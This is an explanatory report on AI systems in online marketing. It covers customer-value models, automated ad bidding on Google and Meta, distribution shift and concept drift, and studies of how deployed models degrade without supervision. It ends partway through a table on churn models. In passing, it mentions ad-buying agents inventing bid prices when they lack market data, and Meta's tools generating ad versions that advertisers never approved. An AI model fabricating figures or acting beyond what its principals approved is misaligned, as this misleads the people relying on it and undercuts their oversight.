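# The set-and-forget problem: why AI systems in marketing degrade when nobody supervises them

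## What marketing models do, and how a passed check goes out of date

In April 2024, The Verge's *Meta's 'set it and forget it' AI ad tools are misfiring* reported that the automated advertising tools of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had overspent in February. According to the article, Meta had promoted the tools in similar terms on its earnings calls. The set-and-forget problem is not limited to Meta. A business tests an AI system that picks customers, sets prices for advertising space or writes advertisements. The system passes, and the people who tested it move on to other work. Later the customers or the data change, or the supplier replaces the model, and the test result may no longer show how well the system works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes such failures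 as silent because the software keeps running and returning valid answers while the quality of those answers falls.

### One retailer's pipeline

An online clothes shop's marketing pipeline is the chain of data, models and software that picks an audience, sets a price, produces a message and records the result.

The chain begins with customer scoring, which forecasts how likely a person is to buy, how much she will spend, or whether she is about to stop shopping with the company. *Customer Lifetime Value Prediction Using Embeddings* (Chamberlain, Cardoso and colleagues, 2017) gives an unusually full description of the system at ASOS, the British fashion retailer. The description is old now, but the design is easy to follow. ASOS had 12.5 million active customers and offered free delivery and returns, so a customer who sent most things back could cost the company more than she brought in.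 The model used 132 facts about each customer, the most important being the number of past orders, to estimate her spending, net of returns, over the next year. Other software used the estimates to decide which customers to pursue and how much to spend on keeping those who seemed about to leave.

Smaller shops can rent the same kind of model from a software company. Klaviyo, which sells email-marketing software, builds a customer-value model from each shop's own orders if at least 500 customers have bought something and the order history goes back 180 days. It warns clients that the predictions work best as averages over many people. In its example, five customers are forecast to place 1.43, 0.25, 3.12, 0.78 and 2.97 orders. Nobody can place 1.43 orders, but the five together should place about nine, and that total can be right even if every individual forecast is wrong.

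Next the shop has to buy advertising space. When somebody types a search, the platform (a company such as Google or Meta that sells advertising space and runs the models that place the advertisements) holds an auction, and a bidding model decides what the shop offers. Google's version, Smart Bidding, uses more than 20 signals at that moment, including the device, the location, the time of day and the words of the search, according to *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer on the trade site PPC Land. Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains that when the shop wants as many sales as possible, or sales at a target cost, the model predicts the chance of a conversion (the action the advertiser wants, usually a purchase or a sign-up) before it sets the bid. In a simplified example with invented figures, a shop willing to pay £20 for a sale can offer 80p for a click that has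 a 4% chance of leading to one, and 20p for a click that has a 1% chance. An error in the predicted chance therefore makes the bid too high or too low.

Models also produce the advertisements themselves. Google's text customisation feature takes phrases from the shop's web pages and adds text from a generative model. Rijo reports that Google refreshes this material at least every 48 hours and runs the machine-written version only where it predicts a better result than from the advertiser's own copy. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a Meta tool that makes several versions of one video, with different lengths, captions or endings. Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* covers Meta's "brand memory" feature, which learns a brand's identity from its existing advertisements and uses it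 to generate new ones.

The newest part is the agent, software that takes a goal and carries out the many steps towards it with little supervision. Meta already sells much of this as Advantage+. Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026) says that the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and Meta's system decides the rest. In October 2026 Meta added agents that create and adjust campaigns to Ads Manager, its control panel for advertisers, as Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026) reported. Mark Zuckerberg's stated aim, as summarised in Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), is for advertisers to type in a credit card number and a business goal and leave everything else to AI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that this could happen by the end of 2026, but the media buyers whom Marketing Brew interviewed expected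 it to take much longer. There are signs that the technology is immature. In July 2026 IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, added a field to its agent protocols to stop buying agents from making up bid prices when they have no real market data, Rijo notes.

### Who changes the models, and when

A frozen model stays as it was when it was tested until somebody replaces it. The language model behind a shop's advertisements or customer chat can be frozen in this way. Google advises developers who build on its Gemini models to use a specific "stable" version for most live applications, and says that stable versions usually do not change. But a provider can still withdraw a frozen model. Google has shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, once its workhorse model, so any shop that chose it because it would not change has had to switch to another.

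A developer can also point the shop's software at a name such as gemini-flash-latest, which Google switches to the newest model with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a third-party copy of Google's release notes, records that the name switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. A shop that used that name to generate its product descriptions got a new model without changing its own code. This is a supplier update, a change that the provider makes to a model or its settings.

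Scoring and bidding models mostly change by retraining, which means fitting them again on newer data. ASOS did this every day, and Klaviyo does it at least once a week. Google says that Smart Bidding updates its algorithms continuously and gives more weight to recent data, while allowing for how long customers take to buy. Some companies wait for a trigger instead. *VALOR* (2026), an account of a sales-scoring system at a global cloud provider, describes software that compares live data with a reference sample and starts retraining when the difference passes a threshold. The new version must then pass an offline test before it is used. Retraining on a schedule is more common, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, partly because there is little evidence on when more sophisticated methods would do better. The study also notes that until the new version is live,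 the old one keeps making predictions even though conditions have changed.

So on a given Tuesday, the imaginary shop may be running four things that its staff didn't change: a scoring model that Klaviyo refitted on Sunday, a bidding model that Google adjusted an hour ago, advertisements that nobody at the shop has read, and a language model whose version nobody has checked since spring.

### What a launch check establishes

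A launch check is any test or review that a system passes before use, such as an accuracy test, a brand review of the advertising copy or an audit for bias. Systems can do very well on these checks. In *Modelling customer lifetime-value in the retail banking industry*, Cowan, Mercuri and Khraishi (2023) used a model to rank a British bank's customers by how likely they were to take up an investment product. In testing, the top tenth were 3.2 times more likely to take one up within a year than a customer picked at random.

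That is good evidence that one version of the model ranked one bank's customers well in one period. It is only indirect evidence about other years and no evidence about other versions. The bank's test of its spending forecasts was fairly strict because it used a later period than the one the model had learned from, and the forecast error was 43% lower than that of a popular baseline method. But that later period was also in the past by the time anyone could read the result.

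The ASOS team faced a more severe version of this difficulty because its model forecast a year's spending, so nobody could know how accurate a forecast was until a year later. This wait between a prediction and the result that shows whether it was right is the outcome delay. Chamberlain and colleagues got round it by having the model forecast from past dates, for which they already knew the results. In predicting which customers would stop buying, the model scored 0.798 on a measure called AUC. This means that, given a random customer who left and a random one who stayed, the model gave the leaver the higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

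The outcome delay also affected the training data. Learning how behaviour predicts a year's spending required data on customers whose year was already over, so the training data paired what people did between two years and one year ago with what they spent in the past year. A version that ASOS fitted today would still reflect how customers' behaviour up to a year ago related to their spending since. The check on past dates had the same limit, since it could only show that the method would have worked on those dates.

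Brand reviews can go out of date much faster. A reviewer approves particular sentences, so if Google refreshes the text every 48 hours, approval of Monday's wording is little evidence that Thursday's is acceptable. The shop could instead approve the generator after reading a few hundred samples of its output, but that approval would again be based on a sample from one version on one date.

### Two ways for the data to move

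A little notation makes the trouble exact. Let x stand for what the model receives about a customer (past orders, device, country) and y for what the customer then does, buy or not buy. P(x, y) is the probability of each combination, and it always splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first factor, P(x), describes which customers turn up. The second, P(y|x), describes how customers of a given description behave, by giving the probability of each outcome. Distribution shift is any change in P(x, y) between the data a model was trained or checked on and the data it now receives.

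A shift must come from one of the two factors or both. In input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Different people arrive, but each kind of person behaves as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program was not trained on cartoons. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. People of the same description now behave differently, so the relation the model learned no longer holds.

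Papers define "concept drift" differently. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses it for a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022), a paper on fairness in prediction, reserves it for changes in P(y|x) where P(x) stays the same. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), by Webb, Hyde and colleagues, apply it to any change in P(x, y), and the 2015 paper calls a change in P(y|x) "class drift". The algebra is the same in all four. This report uses the *Frouros* definition.

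Webb and colleagues summarise a disagreement over which factor to worry about. Kelly and colleagues suggested in 1999 that a change in P(y|x) matters most, because a model cannot stay accurate after one without an update. Tsymbal argued in 2004 that changes in P(x) matter too, because when a type of case becomes more frequent, so do the model's mistakes on that type. I think most readers would agree that both are right, but about different situations.

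### Three causes of degradation

Degradation is a fall in how well a deployed system does its task, whatever the cause, and the algebra leaves the cause open.

A passed check often goes out of date because the world has changed. A rival opens, a style goes out of fashion, or a recession makes shoppers more careful. In 2021 Apple gave iPhone users an easy way to opt out of tracking by other companies' apps, and targeted advertising became somewhat less effective because advertisers had less data, according to The Verge. Regular changes are easier to design for. ASOS calculated its customer facts over exactly twelve months because any other window would have made them rise and fall with the seasons, though no choice of window can prepare a model for a one-off change like Apple's.

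The model can also change, through retraining, a supplier update or a new setting. Even if the customers and their behaviour stay the same, so that P(x, y) has not changed, the system acts differently because the same x now produces a different output. Measuring the customers more carefully will not reveal the cause. Since late 2024 Meta has been rolling out Andromeda, a new system for matching advertisements to users. Agencies told Marketing Brew that it rewards showing a variety of distinct advertisements to a broad audience, whereas the older practice was to aim one campaign at a chosen segment. Hayley Owen, a media director at the agency Deutsch, compared her team's hunt for features that Meta had turned on without telling them to a game of Whac-A-Mole. A Meta spokesperson replied that since March 2026 an advertiser who opts out of the automated creative features keeps that preference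 in later campaigns. Some of these changes may well be improvements, but the launch check tested the system as it was before them.

The remaining cause is that the system changes its own data and audience. Suppose the imaginary shop's model flags customers who are likely to leave, and the shop sends them a discount that persuades some to stay. At the next retraining, the records contain many people who showed the warning signs and stayed, so the model learns that the signs are harmless, and the shop stops sending discounts to the customers who need them. Bidding can also narrow the audience. A model that rates a group low will bid little for it, win few of its clicks, and collect little of the data that could prove the rating wrong.

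*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* gives this a formal basis. It shows that using a predictor in a decision can itself cause concept drift, even when the inputs do not change, and that the drift can affect fairness as well as accuracy. Launching a model can therefore make the bias audit that cleared it out of date. How often this happens in live marketing is an empirical question that the result does not settle. Naveed and colleagues note that changes to models, data pipelines and downstream applications can also set off unexpected interactions and feedback loops, which makes a fault hard to trace to a single cause.

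### An example with two groups

An invented example illustrates the difference between input shift and concept drift. The shop has two groups of visitors. At launch, group A makes up 80% of visitors and buys at a rate of 4%, while group B makes up 20% and buys at 1%. The model scores each group at its true rate. Average conversion is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%.

| | Share A / B | A buys | B buys | Average conversion | Model's scores |
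|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80 / 20 | 4% | 1% | 3.4% | Right |
| Input shift | 40 / 60 | 4% | 1% | 2.2% | Still right |
| Concept drift | 80 / 20 | 2% | 1% | 1.8% | Wrong for A |

In the second row, the audience has moved to 40/60 and the average has dropped by more than a third, to 2.2%, but group A still buys at 4% and group B at 1%, as the model predicts. In the third row, the shares are the same as at launch, but group A's rate has halved. The average is 1.8%, and the score for four visitors in five is now double what it should be. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see a large change in the second row and none in the third. Webb and colleagues describe a similar case with two products in equal shares, where the defect rate halves for one of them and the model becomes less accurate even though the product has improved.

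This example assumes that the shop pays its full bid, at the earlier prices of 80p for a click from group A and 20p for one from group B. At launch, 1,000 clicks cost £680 and bring 34 sales, at £20 per sale. After the input shift, 1,000 clicks cost £440 and bring 22 sales, so the shop sells less but does not overpay, because each sale still costs £20. After the concept drift, 1,000 clicks cost £680 again but bring only 18 sales, at nearly £38 per sale.

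The shop could not tell from the average alone which of these had happened. Webb and colleagues point out that the overall rate of an outcome cannot change unless P(x) or P(y|x) does, so a fall shows that at least one of them has changed. But the shop would also see 2.2% if the shares had stayed at 80/20 and group A's rate had slipped to 2.5%. To distinguish the two cases, it needs sales by group, which arrive only after the outcome delay.

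The example also makes input shift look less harmful than it usually is, because it assumes that the score for group B was right at launch. Suppose the launch check used 1,000 visitors. About 200 of them came from group B, and at a rate of 1% they made about two purchases. By chance alone, such a sample would contain no purchases from group B about one time in seven, and four or more about as often, so the check could hardly tell a true rate of 1% from one of 2%. This illustrates Tsymbal's point, because a bad score for group B would have affected a fifth of the audience at launch and would affect three fifths after the shift.

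## The case for leaving automated campaigns alone

The shop in the last example paid nearly £38 for each sale because its model kept its launch scores after group A's behaviour changed. Google and Meta say their bidding models keep learning from new sales and use information no single advertiser has. They also warn that frequent manual changes can make results worse. On this view, an advertiser should give an automated campaign a goal and a budget and then mostly leave it alone.

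### How automated bidding works

Google's Target CPA setting (CPA stands for cost per action) lets an advertiser name the average price it wants to pay for a sale. It prices clicks in the same way as the earlier £20 example, by a rule that AdEspresso, which sells advertising software, gives as:

bid per click = predicted conversion rate × target cost per sale

If the target is $40 per sale and the predicted conversion rate is 2%, the bid is 0.02 × $40 = $0.80 per click. At that rate, one click in fifty leads to a sale, so each sale costs 50 × $0.80 = $40.

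Suppose the true rate then falls to 1%, perhaps because a rival has cut its prices. The model still bids $0.80, but the advertiser now needs a hundred clicks for each sale, so each sale costs $80. As the drop in sales shows up in the data, the model lowers its predicted rate. Once the prediction reaches 1%, the model bids $0.40 and a sale costs $40 again. These figures are invented and assume, as before, that the advertiser pays its full bid.

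| | Predicted rate | True rate | Bid per click | Sales per 1,000 clicks | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | $0.80 | 20 | $40 |
| Just after it | 2% | 1% | $0.80 | 10 | $80 |
| Partly relearned | 1.5% | 1% | $0.60 | 10 | $60 |
| Relearned | 1% | 1% | $0.40 | 10 | $40 |

How long the expensive stage lasts depends largely on the number of clicks. One sale from 100 clicks would prove little, because a campaign with a true conversion rate of 2% would do that badly about 40% of the time. Ten sales from 1,000 clicks would be much stronger evidence, because the same campaign would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

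Sales also take time to follow clicks. In Google's example, most clicks that lead to a sale do so within two days, and the system adjusts in about two days. At 1,000 clicks a day, two days of bidding $0.80 instead of $0.40 would waste $800. A marketer who set bids by hand and reviewed them once a month could waste $12,000. The platforms' best argument is that continuous updating limits the damage when the market changes, even though it also makes a launch check go out of date.

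Google gives recent clicks less weight for businesses with a long wait between click and sale, such as car dealers, than for those with a short wait, such as clothes shops. Otherwise the model would cut its bids whenever sales were late. The same adjustment presumably slows its response to a real fall in sales, which at first looks like a delay. The adjustment also fails when the data includes sales that aren't real, as it sometimes does.

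Relearning also restores the cost of a sale but not the number of sales. At $0.40 the advertiser loses auctions it used to win, so it sells less than before, and no bidding model can make up for a rival's lower price.

### What the platforms know that advertisers don't

Google's *About Smart Bidding* claims that the system considers more factors than any person or team could. Advertisers can adjust bids by hand for some of these, such as device and location. Only the automated system has access to others, such as the shopper's browser and how the advertiser's price compares with competitors' prices in the same auction.

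The way device, place and time combine also matters. Google describes a mortgage lender whose conversion rate is 20% lower on phones than on computers. If people research mortgages on their phones before work, phone users are good prospects in the mornings, and a lender that bids 20% less on phones would bid too little then. Separate corrections for device, place and time can also multiply into an absurdly high bid. A person could fix one such case, but Google sets millions of bids every second.

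A new campaign has few results of its own, so Smart Bidding starts with results from similar searches elsewhere in the advertiser's account and gradually refines its estimates as the campaign's own results come in. An advertiser setting bids by hand would have to guess or pay for a long trial.

Meta has a similar argument. Apple's 2021 tracking change deprived Meta of much of the data that linked ads to later purchases. Rijo explains that estimating the missing links took more data than any one advertiser could supply, and Advantage+ grew out of that work.

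All of this makes it plausible that the platforms price a click better than a person would, but it doesn't show that they choose the right people to advertise to, or that the sales they count would not have happened without the ads.

### What the advertiser hands over

Smart Bidding automates bids but leaves most of the campaign to the advertiser. Google's Performance Max automates much more. According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, a single campaign can run across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other channels, with AI handling the bids, budget, audience, advertisements and attribution (deciding which advertisement gets credit for a sale).

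Meta's Advantage+ has three main controls, which Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* sets out:

- **Budget.** The advertiser sets one budget for the campaign, and Meta divides it among the ad sets (groups of advertisements that share an audience and other settings).
- **Audience.** Meta may look beyond the people the advertiser describes, and treats much of that description as a suggestion. At least one ad set must work this way or have similarly loose targeting.
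- **Placement.** The advertisements may appear anywhere they are eligible to run on Meta's services. No ad set may exclude a placement, although the advertiser can still exclude placements for its whole account.

If any one of these is off, the whole campaign loses its Advantage+ status, even if the advertiser has only kept a single ad set out of one placement. A cap on bids or on the cost per result doesn't remove the status, although Meta recommends running without one.

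It is unclear how much the status itself is worth. In *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App*, a post on Meta's developer blog, Graham Mahon (2025) writes that a campaign with the status has reached "an optimal level of automation". A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that Meta does not penalise advertisers for opting out of AI features, but that a campaign with too many manual controls may lose some of the benefits of automation. Jon Loomer, in *Advantage+ Campaign Creation*, a guide for advertisers, doubts that the label does anything by itself and thinks it mainly encourages people to keep the default settings.

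Meta's defaults increasingly favour automation, and advertisers are getting less choice about whether to intervene. According to Meta's *Marketing API changes to Advantage+ audience behaviors* (2025), new ad sets will either have the automated audience switched on or require an explicit choice. Meta also plans to take over decisions about excluded placements, according to screenshots described in EMARKETER's *Meta shifts campaign control from marketers to AI*, but it has given no date.

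### The learning phase

The advice against frequent changes rests mostly on what Meta calls the learning phase. When an ad set is new, or the advertiser has changed it significantly, the system tries it on different people and in different places to learn what works. Some of these trials fail. Meta says, in a definition Loomer quotes, that results are less stable during this period and the cost per action is usually worse.

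Meta's *Understanding and optimizing your ad campaign*, a guide for app developers, says that learning stabilizes once an ad set gets at least 50 events, such as sales, in seven days. At $40 a sale, that would take about $2,000 a week for one ad set and $10,000 for five. A shop spending $500 a week would get about 12 sales and might never leave the learning phase. Meta therefore tells advertisers to combine similar audiences, keep their changes small and make several changes at once, though it concedes that grouping changes makes it harder to tell which one affected the results.

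Google's advice is similar in some ways but differs on target costs. *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* says that a bidding strategy can need up to about 50 conversions, or three times the usual wait between click and sale, to adjust to a new goal. Adding or removing campaigns or keywords can also start a learning period. But Google says that advertisers may change their target cost as often and by as much as they like, because the system changes its bids at once without losing what it has learned. "Don't touch it" is therefore too simple a rule for Google's tools. An advertiser who learns that its profit on each sale has halved should lower its target cost that day.

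The evidence that frequent changes do harm is weaker than the advice suggests. *What Is the Facebook Learning Phase*, by the advertising agency Tinuiti, reproduces Meta figures that compare advertisers that had about 20% of their spending in the learning phase with those that had about 80%. The first group had 17% more conversions and a 15% lower cost per action. But Meta was comparing different advertisers, and those whose campaigns are doing badly have more reason to change them. Small advertisers also take longer to reach the 50 sales that end the learning phase, even if they make few changes. Either could produce the same pattern even if editing did no harm.

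Smartly, whose software adjusts Meta budgets automatically, says these changes do not erase the important part of what the system has learned, because Meta also stores it at the ad set, campaign and account levels. Smartly says Meta's bidding team confirmed this. Smartly has a commercial interest in the answer, but its account is at least compatible with Meta's, since a campaign can become less stable for a while without starting over. The threshold of 50 events may not be fixed either. *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events* describes several weeks in which Loomer's account needed only ten events in three days, before the requirement returned to 50 in seven days without explanation.

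Even an advertiser that never touches its campaign may have to repeat the learning phase. When Meta replaced its older Advantage+ shopping campaigns, moving one to the new format restarted the learning phase, and Meta told developers this was unavoidable. Rijo reports that Meta plans to pause the remaining older campaigns.

Google still tells advertisers to monitor performance once Smart Bidding is running. It suggests judging results over a period with at least 30 conversions, such as a month or longer, so that people don't react to noise. It also asks them to step in before some events. Smart Bidding handles most seasonal changes by itself, but it can't account for a sale that the shop hasn't announced. An advertiser planning a weekend sale that usually raises its conversion rate by 50% can enter that forecast in advance. In the earlier example, this would raise the predicted rate from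 2% to 3% and the bid from $0.80 to $1.20.

### What the platforms' tests compared

Meta has published several figures in support of automation, and they do not all measure the same thing. The oldest comes from Meta's *Introducing New Automation Tools to Increase Sales and Drive Growth* (2022), which reported 15 A/B tests comparing Advantage+ shopping campaigns with the advertisers' usual campaigns. The Advantage+ campaigns had a 12% lower cost per purchase. The announcement doesn't say how Meta chose the advertisers or how much the results varied, and 15 tests is a small number for a product that Meta was about to offer to retailers worldwide.

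A later test gives some idea of what "usual" can mean. Meta's *BYLT Basics*, a case study of a clothing brand, compares the brand's six existing campaigns, some of them aimed at recent customers and website visitors, with a single Advantage+ campaign that had no budget cap. The test ran from August to November 2022, and both sides used the same photographs and videos. The automated campaign again had a 12% lower cost per purchase. That is decent evidence that the new arrangement beat the old one for this brand. But the two differed in structure, audience and budget rules, so the test can't show which of these made the difference. It also had no group without advertising, so it can't show how many customers would have bought anyway.

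Meta's claim that its AI tools improve the return on advertising by 22% is weaker than it sounds, because it compares Advantage+ shopping campaigns with all Meta advertising, as EMARKETER's *AI-Powered Meta Ads Can Deliver Almost 22% Higher Returns* (2024) shows. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, made the claim in *Over Half a Trillion Dollars, 3.4 Million U.S. Jobs* (2025). Advertisers made $4.52 in sales for each dollar they spent with the tools, against an average of $3.71 for all US advertisers on Meta. Meta had already presented both figures at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta leans more heavily in to AI* (2024).

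Meta ran the study itself, using a method from a paper by Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta. The method uses randomised experiments to estimate how many extra sales advertising causes, which is a much better measure of its effect than the number of sales that follow a click. But nothing in Kaplan's account suggests that Meta also chose at random which advertisers used the automated tools. Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns for online shops and other retailers, and these businesses may get higher returns than the average Meta advertiser whatever tools they use. The comparison therefore shows only that advertisers who used the tools had higher returns, which is weaker than Kaplan's claim that the tools "drive" them.

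The most recent study is larger but less relevant. In April 2026, Meta measured more than a million campaigns over about a week and found an average of $4.13 in sales per advertising dollar, 25% more than in 2022, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026). Meta credits its AI improvements. They may well have helped, but the study compares all Meta advertising in two different years, not automated campaigns with manual ones. The figure also measures sales, not profit. A shop that keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales before advertising costs would keep about 83 cents of the $4.13 and lose about 17 cents on each advertising dollar.

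Google's evidence has a similar gap. Its bidding guide reports, from Google's own data for March and April 2021, that advertisers who switched from a target cost to a target return on spending got 14% more sales value at a similar return. Both settings are automated, so the comparison doesn't show whether automation beats a person.

Haus, a company that measures advertising, found a less favourable result when it reviewed 640 experiments its clients had run over 18 months. The experiments switched advertising off in some regions and compared total sales there with sales elsewhere. AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)* reports that Advantage+ beat manual campaigns in 42% of the tests. It brought in 12% less in extra sales per dollar, even though daily spending was 18% lower. Lower spending usually gives a higher return per dollar,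 because the first dollars of a budget tend to reach the easiest customers.

Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested that Meta's system may be so good at finding likely buyers that it advertises to people who were going to buy anyway. That would explain how Advantage+ could look better in Meta's count of purchases but worse in a count of extra sales. Haus's average client spent about $1 million a month on Meta, so the result may not apply to a small shop with nobody to manage its campaigns. The study also did not account for Meta's recent improvements to Andromeda. Kory advised each company to test the tools for itself.

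Together, these studies give a fair reason to try automated campaigns. But none of them compares automated campaigns that people supervise with ones that people ignore, and that comparison is needed to justify leaving the campaigns alone.

### Adoption and the plan for full automation

Automated buying is already normal. Google said in 2021 that more than 80% of its advertisers used automated bidding. All six of the largest US social media companies now offer automated campaigns, according to EMARKETER. Jeremy Schulkin, senior vice-president at the agency Hawke Media, told Marketing Brew in 2026 that Advantage+ accounts for 60% to 70% of the agency's spending on Meta. PPC Land cites Meta's marketing chief as saying that more than 8 million advertisers use the company's generative ad tools.

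Surveys give lower numbers. EMARKETER's *Retailers bet on Meta's AI-powered ad suite* cites research by DoubleVerify and Sapio Research in which 46% of marketers said in 2025 that they used AI to set bids and adjust campaigns in progress, up from 41% a year earlier. Survey numbers may be lower partly because of what people count as AI. None of these figures shows that users are satisfied, and some users may not have chosen a tool that is on by default.

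Meta's reported target of full automation by the end of 2026 is now less than three months away. Many of the parts exist, including Advantage+ and the new campaign agents. But in June 2026 Meta was still testing the tool meant to bring the planning, testing and improvement of advertisements into one place, with a wider release due in the following months. It was also testing a way for an advertiser's staff to approve changes to an advertisement, which suggests it expects people to keep supervising. TechRadar's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026) reports that Meta expects advertisers to become more like managers who supply product information and brand material, a more modest plan than one in which they supply only a credit card number and a business goal.

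The media buyers Marketing Brew interviewed did not oppose automation in general. Daniel Johnson of the agency We Scale Startups had seen gains from some of Meta's tools for running campaigns, but in his regular tests, its tools for making ads consistently did worse than the outside systems he uses. Hayley Owen of Deutsch had yet to find a client that wanted Meta's AI to alter its ads. Brands have some reason for caution, because Meta's tools have produced versions that the advertiser never approved. Owen still felt pressure to accept some lower-risk suggestions in case refusing them hurt performance, although Meta denies that refusing has this effect.

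Agencies sell human labour, so they have as much to gain from finding the tools inadequate as Meta has from praising them. Schulkin's criticism is harder to dismiss because his agency puts most of its Meta budget through Advantage+. He said Advantage+ still spends too much on poor placements and on groups and regions that show little interest, and that people will need to stay involved for "quite some time".

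## The case for continuous supervision: how models age and audiences change

Engineers who run machine-learning systems have a more general reason than Schulkin's for keeping people involved. As the audience becomes less like the one in the launch check, the result of that check becomes weaker evidence of how well the system works, even if the system stays the same.

A little mathematics shows how much weaker. Suppose a check found that a model was right in 90% of cases. Let d be the share of cases that one would have to replace to turn the launch population into today's (statisticians call this the total variation distance). At worst, every replacement turns a right answer into a wrong one, so:

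accuracy today ≥ accuracy at launch − d

In the earlier example of input shift, group A shrank from 80% of visitors to 40%, so d is 0.4. A model that scored 90% at launch is then guaranteed to score only 50% today. Its true accuracy is probably higher, and may even have improved. But d also includes changes in how people behave, which the shop can't measure until its sales results arrive, so it doesn't know how fast the guarantee is shrinking.

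Companies that sell monitoring tools make the practical case. Helen Gu, the founder of InsightFinder, told Tech Brew that this kind of change is hard to detect because no single metric describes it and a company has to track its measurements over time. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the AI company Dataiku, said that businesses need their own tests to manage their model suppliers. Both have a commercial interest, but standards bodies have also taken up the subject. In 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on monitoring deployed AI. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy models lose.

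### What the 91% figure measures

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that in 91% of the cases they tested, models got worse as the time since their last training increased. The figure doesn't measure what share of all AI models fail or how much accuracy they lose.

The team used 32 sets of dated records from four industries. Two covered the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, four covered delays to patients' examinations at a hospital's outpatient facilities, 15 covered departure delays at US airports, and 11 covered the next day's closing price of large US companies' shares. They fitted four standard types of model to each:

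- a linear regression with a penalty on large weights
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees
- gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones
- a neural network

This gave 128 combinations of model and data. The team then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one picked a random launch date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested that model on data from a random number of days later. They compared the two errors:

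relative error = mean squared error at the later date ÷ mean squared error at launch

A value of 1 means the model has not aged, while a value of 2 means its squared error has doubled, so its typical error has grown by about 41%. All the models started well, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If a model explained 80% at launch, doubling its squared error would reduce that to 60%, assuming the outcome varied as much as before.

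Vela and colleagues saw degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, or about 116 of them. They do not give a threshold for what counted as degradation, and the 91% does not correspond to a common size of loss. The combinations also overlap a good deal, since 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or the stock market.

The patterns of ageing are more informative than the headline figure. Some models hardly aged for several years, even when the data had drifted, while others got worse gradually. One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression trained and tested on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad results widened, so a manager who watched only the median would have missed the problem. Some errors rose and fell once a year, although the records showed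 no obvious seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

A frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so if the error rises, that distribution must have changed. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon from changes in the data therefore seems too strong. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but slower changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes could remain. Their results do show that the same change in the data can ruin one model and barely affect another. A drift alarm (an automatic warning that live data differ from a reference sample) can't distinguish those two cases from the data alone.

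None of the 32 datasets came from marketing, and the models were not retrained after launch. The study is therefore good evidence against leaving a frozen model unchecked, but much weaker evidence about a bidding model that Google updates continuously. Vela and colleagues recommend measuring a live model's error as often as possible and alerting its users when the error passes a limit. They also suggest running this kind of ageing test before choosing a model, which a shop with several years of order records could do before launch.

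### How long marketing models stay accurate

The closest marketing evidence concerns churn models, which predict whether a customer will leave. Risselada, Verhoef and Bijmolt (2010), in *Staying Power of Churn Prediction Models*, tested them on the customers of a Dutch internet provider and a Dutch health insurer. The internet data ran from January to September 2006, in four periods of just under ten weeks each. The insurance data covered 2004 through 2006.

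They built each model on data from one period and used it to predict which customers would leave in later ones. They compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted customer traits to estimate the risk of leaving, with decision trees. They also tried averaging 100 models of each type, each fitted to a random resample of the data. They measured success partly by top-decile lift, which is the rate of leaving among the tenth of customers with the highest predicted risk, divided by the rate among all customers.

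The averaged trees predicted best overall, and they identified high-risk customers about as well one period ahead as in the period they had learned from. Beyond that, every method got considerably worse. *Analyzing Behavior in Customer Relationships Accounting for Customer-to-Customer Interactions*, Risselada's (2012) thesis, reprints the study with its full results. The large drop came in the second period after the model-building period for the internet provider, and after a single year for the insurer. A measure of how well the models ranked all the insurer's customers fell to about 0.05, where random selection scores zero.

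On average, the tenth of customers that a newer model rated riskiest included 20% more of those who left than an older model's did. Suppose a company sends a retention offer to 10,000 high-risk customers. If an old model's list includes 1,000 who are about to leave, a newer model's would include about 1,200. The old model still helps, but more of its offers go to customers who aren't about to leave.

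The weights in the logistic regressions show what changed. A weight of β multiplies the odds of leaving by e^β, with the other traits held equal. The table converts some of Risselada's weights this way.

| Customers compared | Odds of leaving, earlier | Odds of leaving, later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet: medium-speed connection, relative to slow | 2.2 times (first period) | 0.6 times (third period) |
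| Internet: aged 65 or over, relative to 25–35 | 0.7 times (first period) | 0.7 times (third period) |
| Insurance: package 7, relative to package 0 | 0.4 times (2004) | 2.1 times (2006) |

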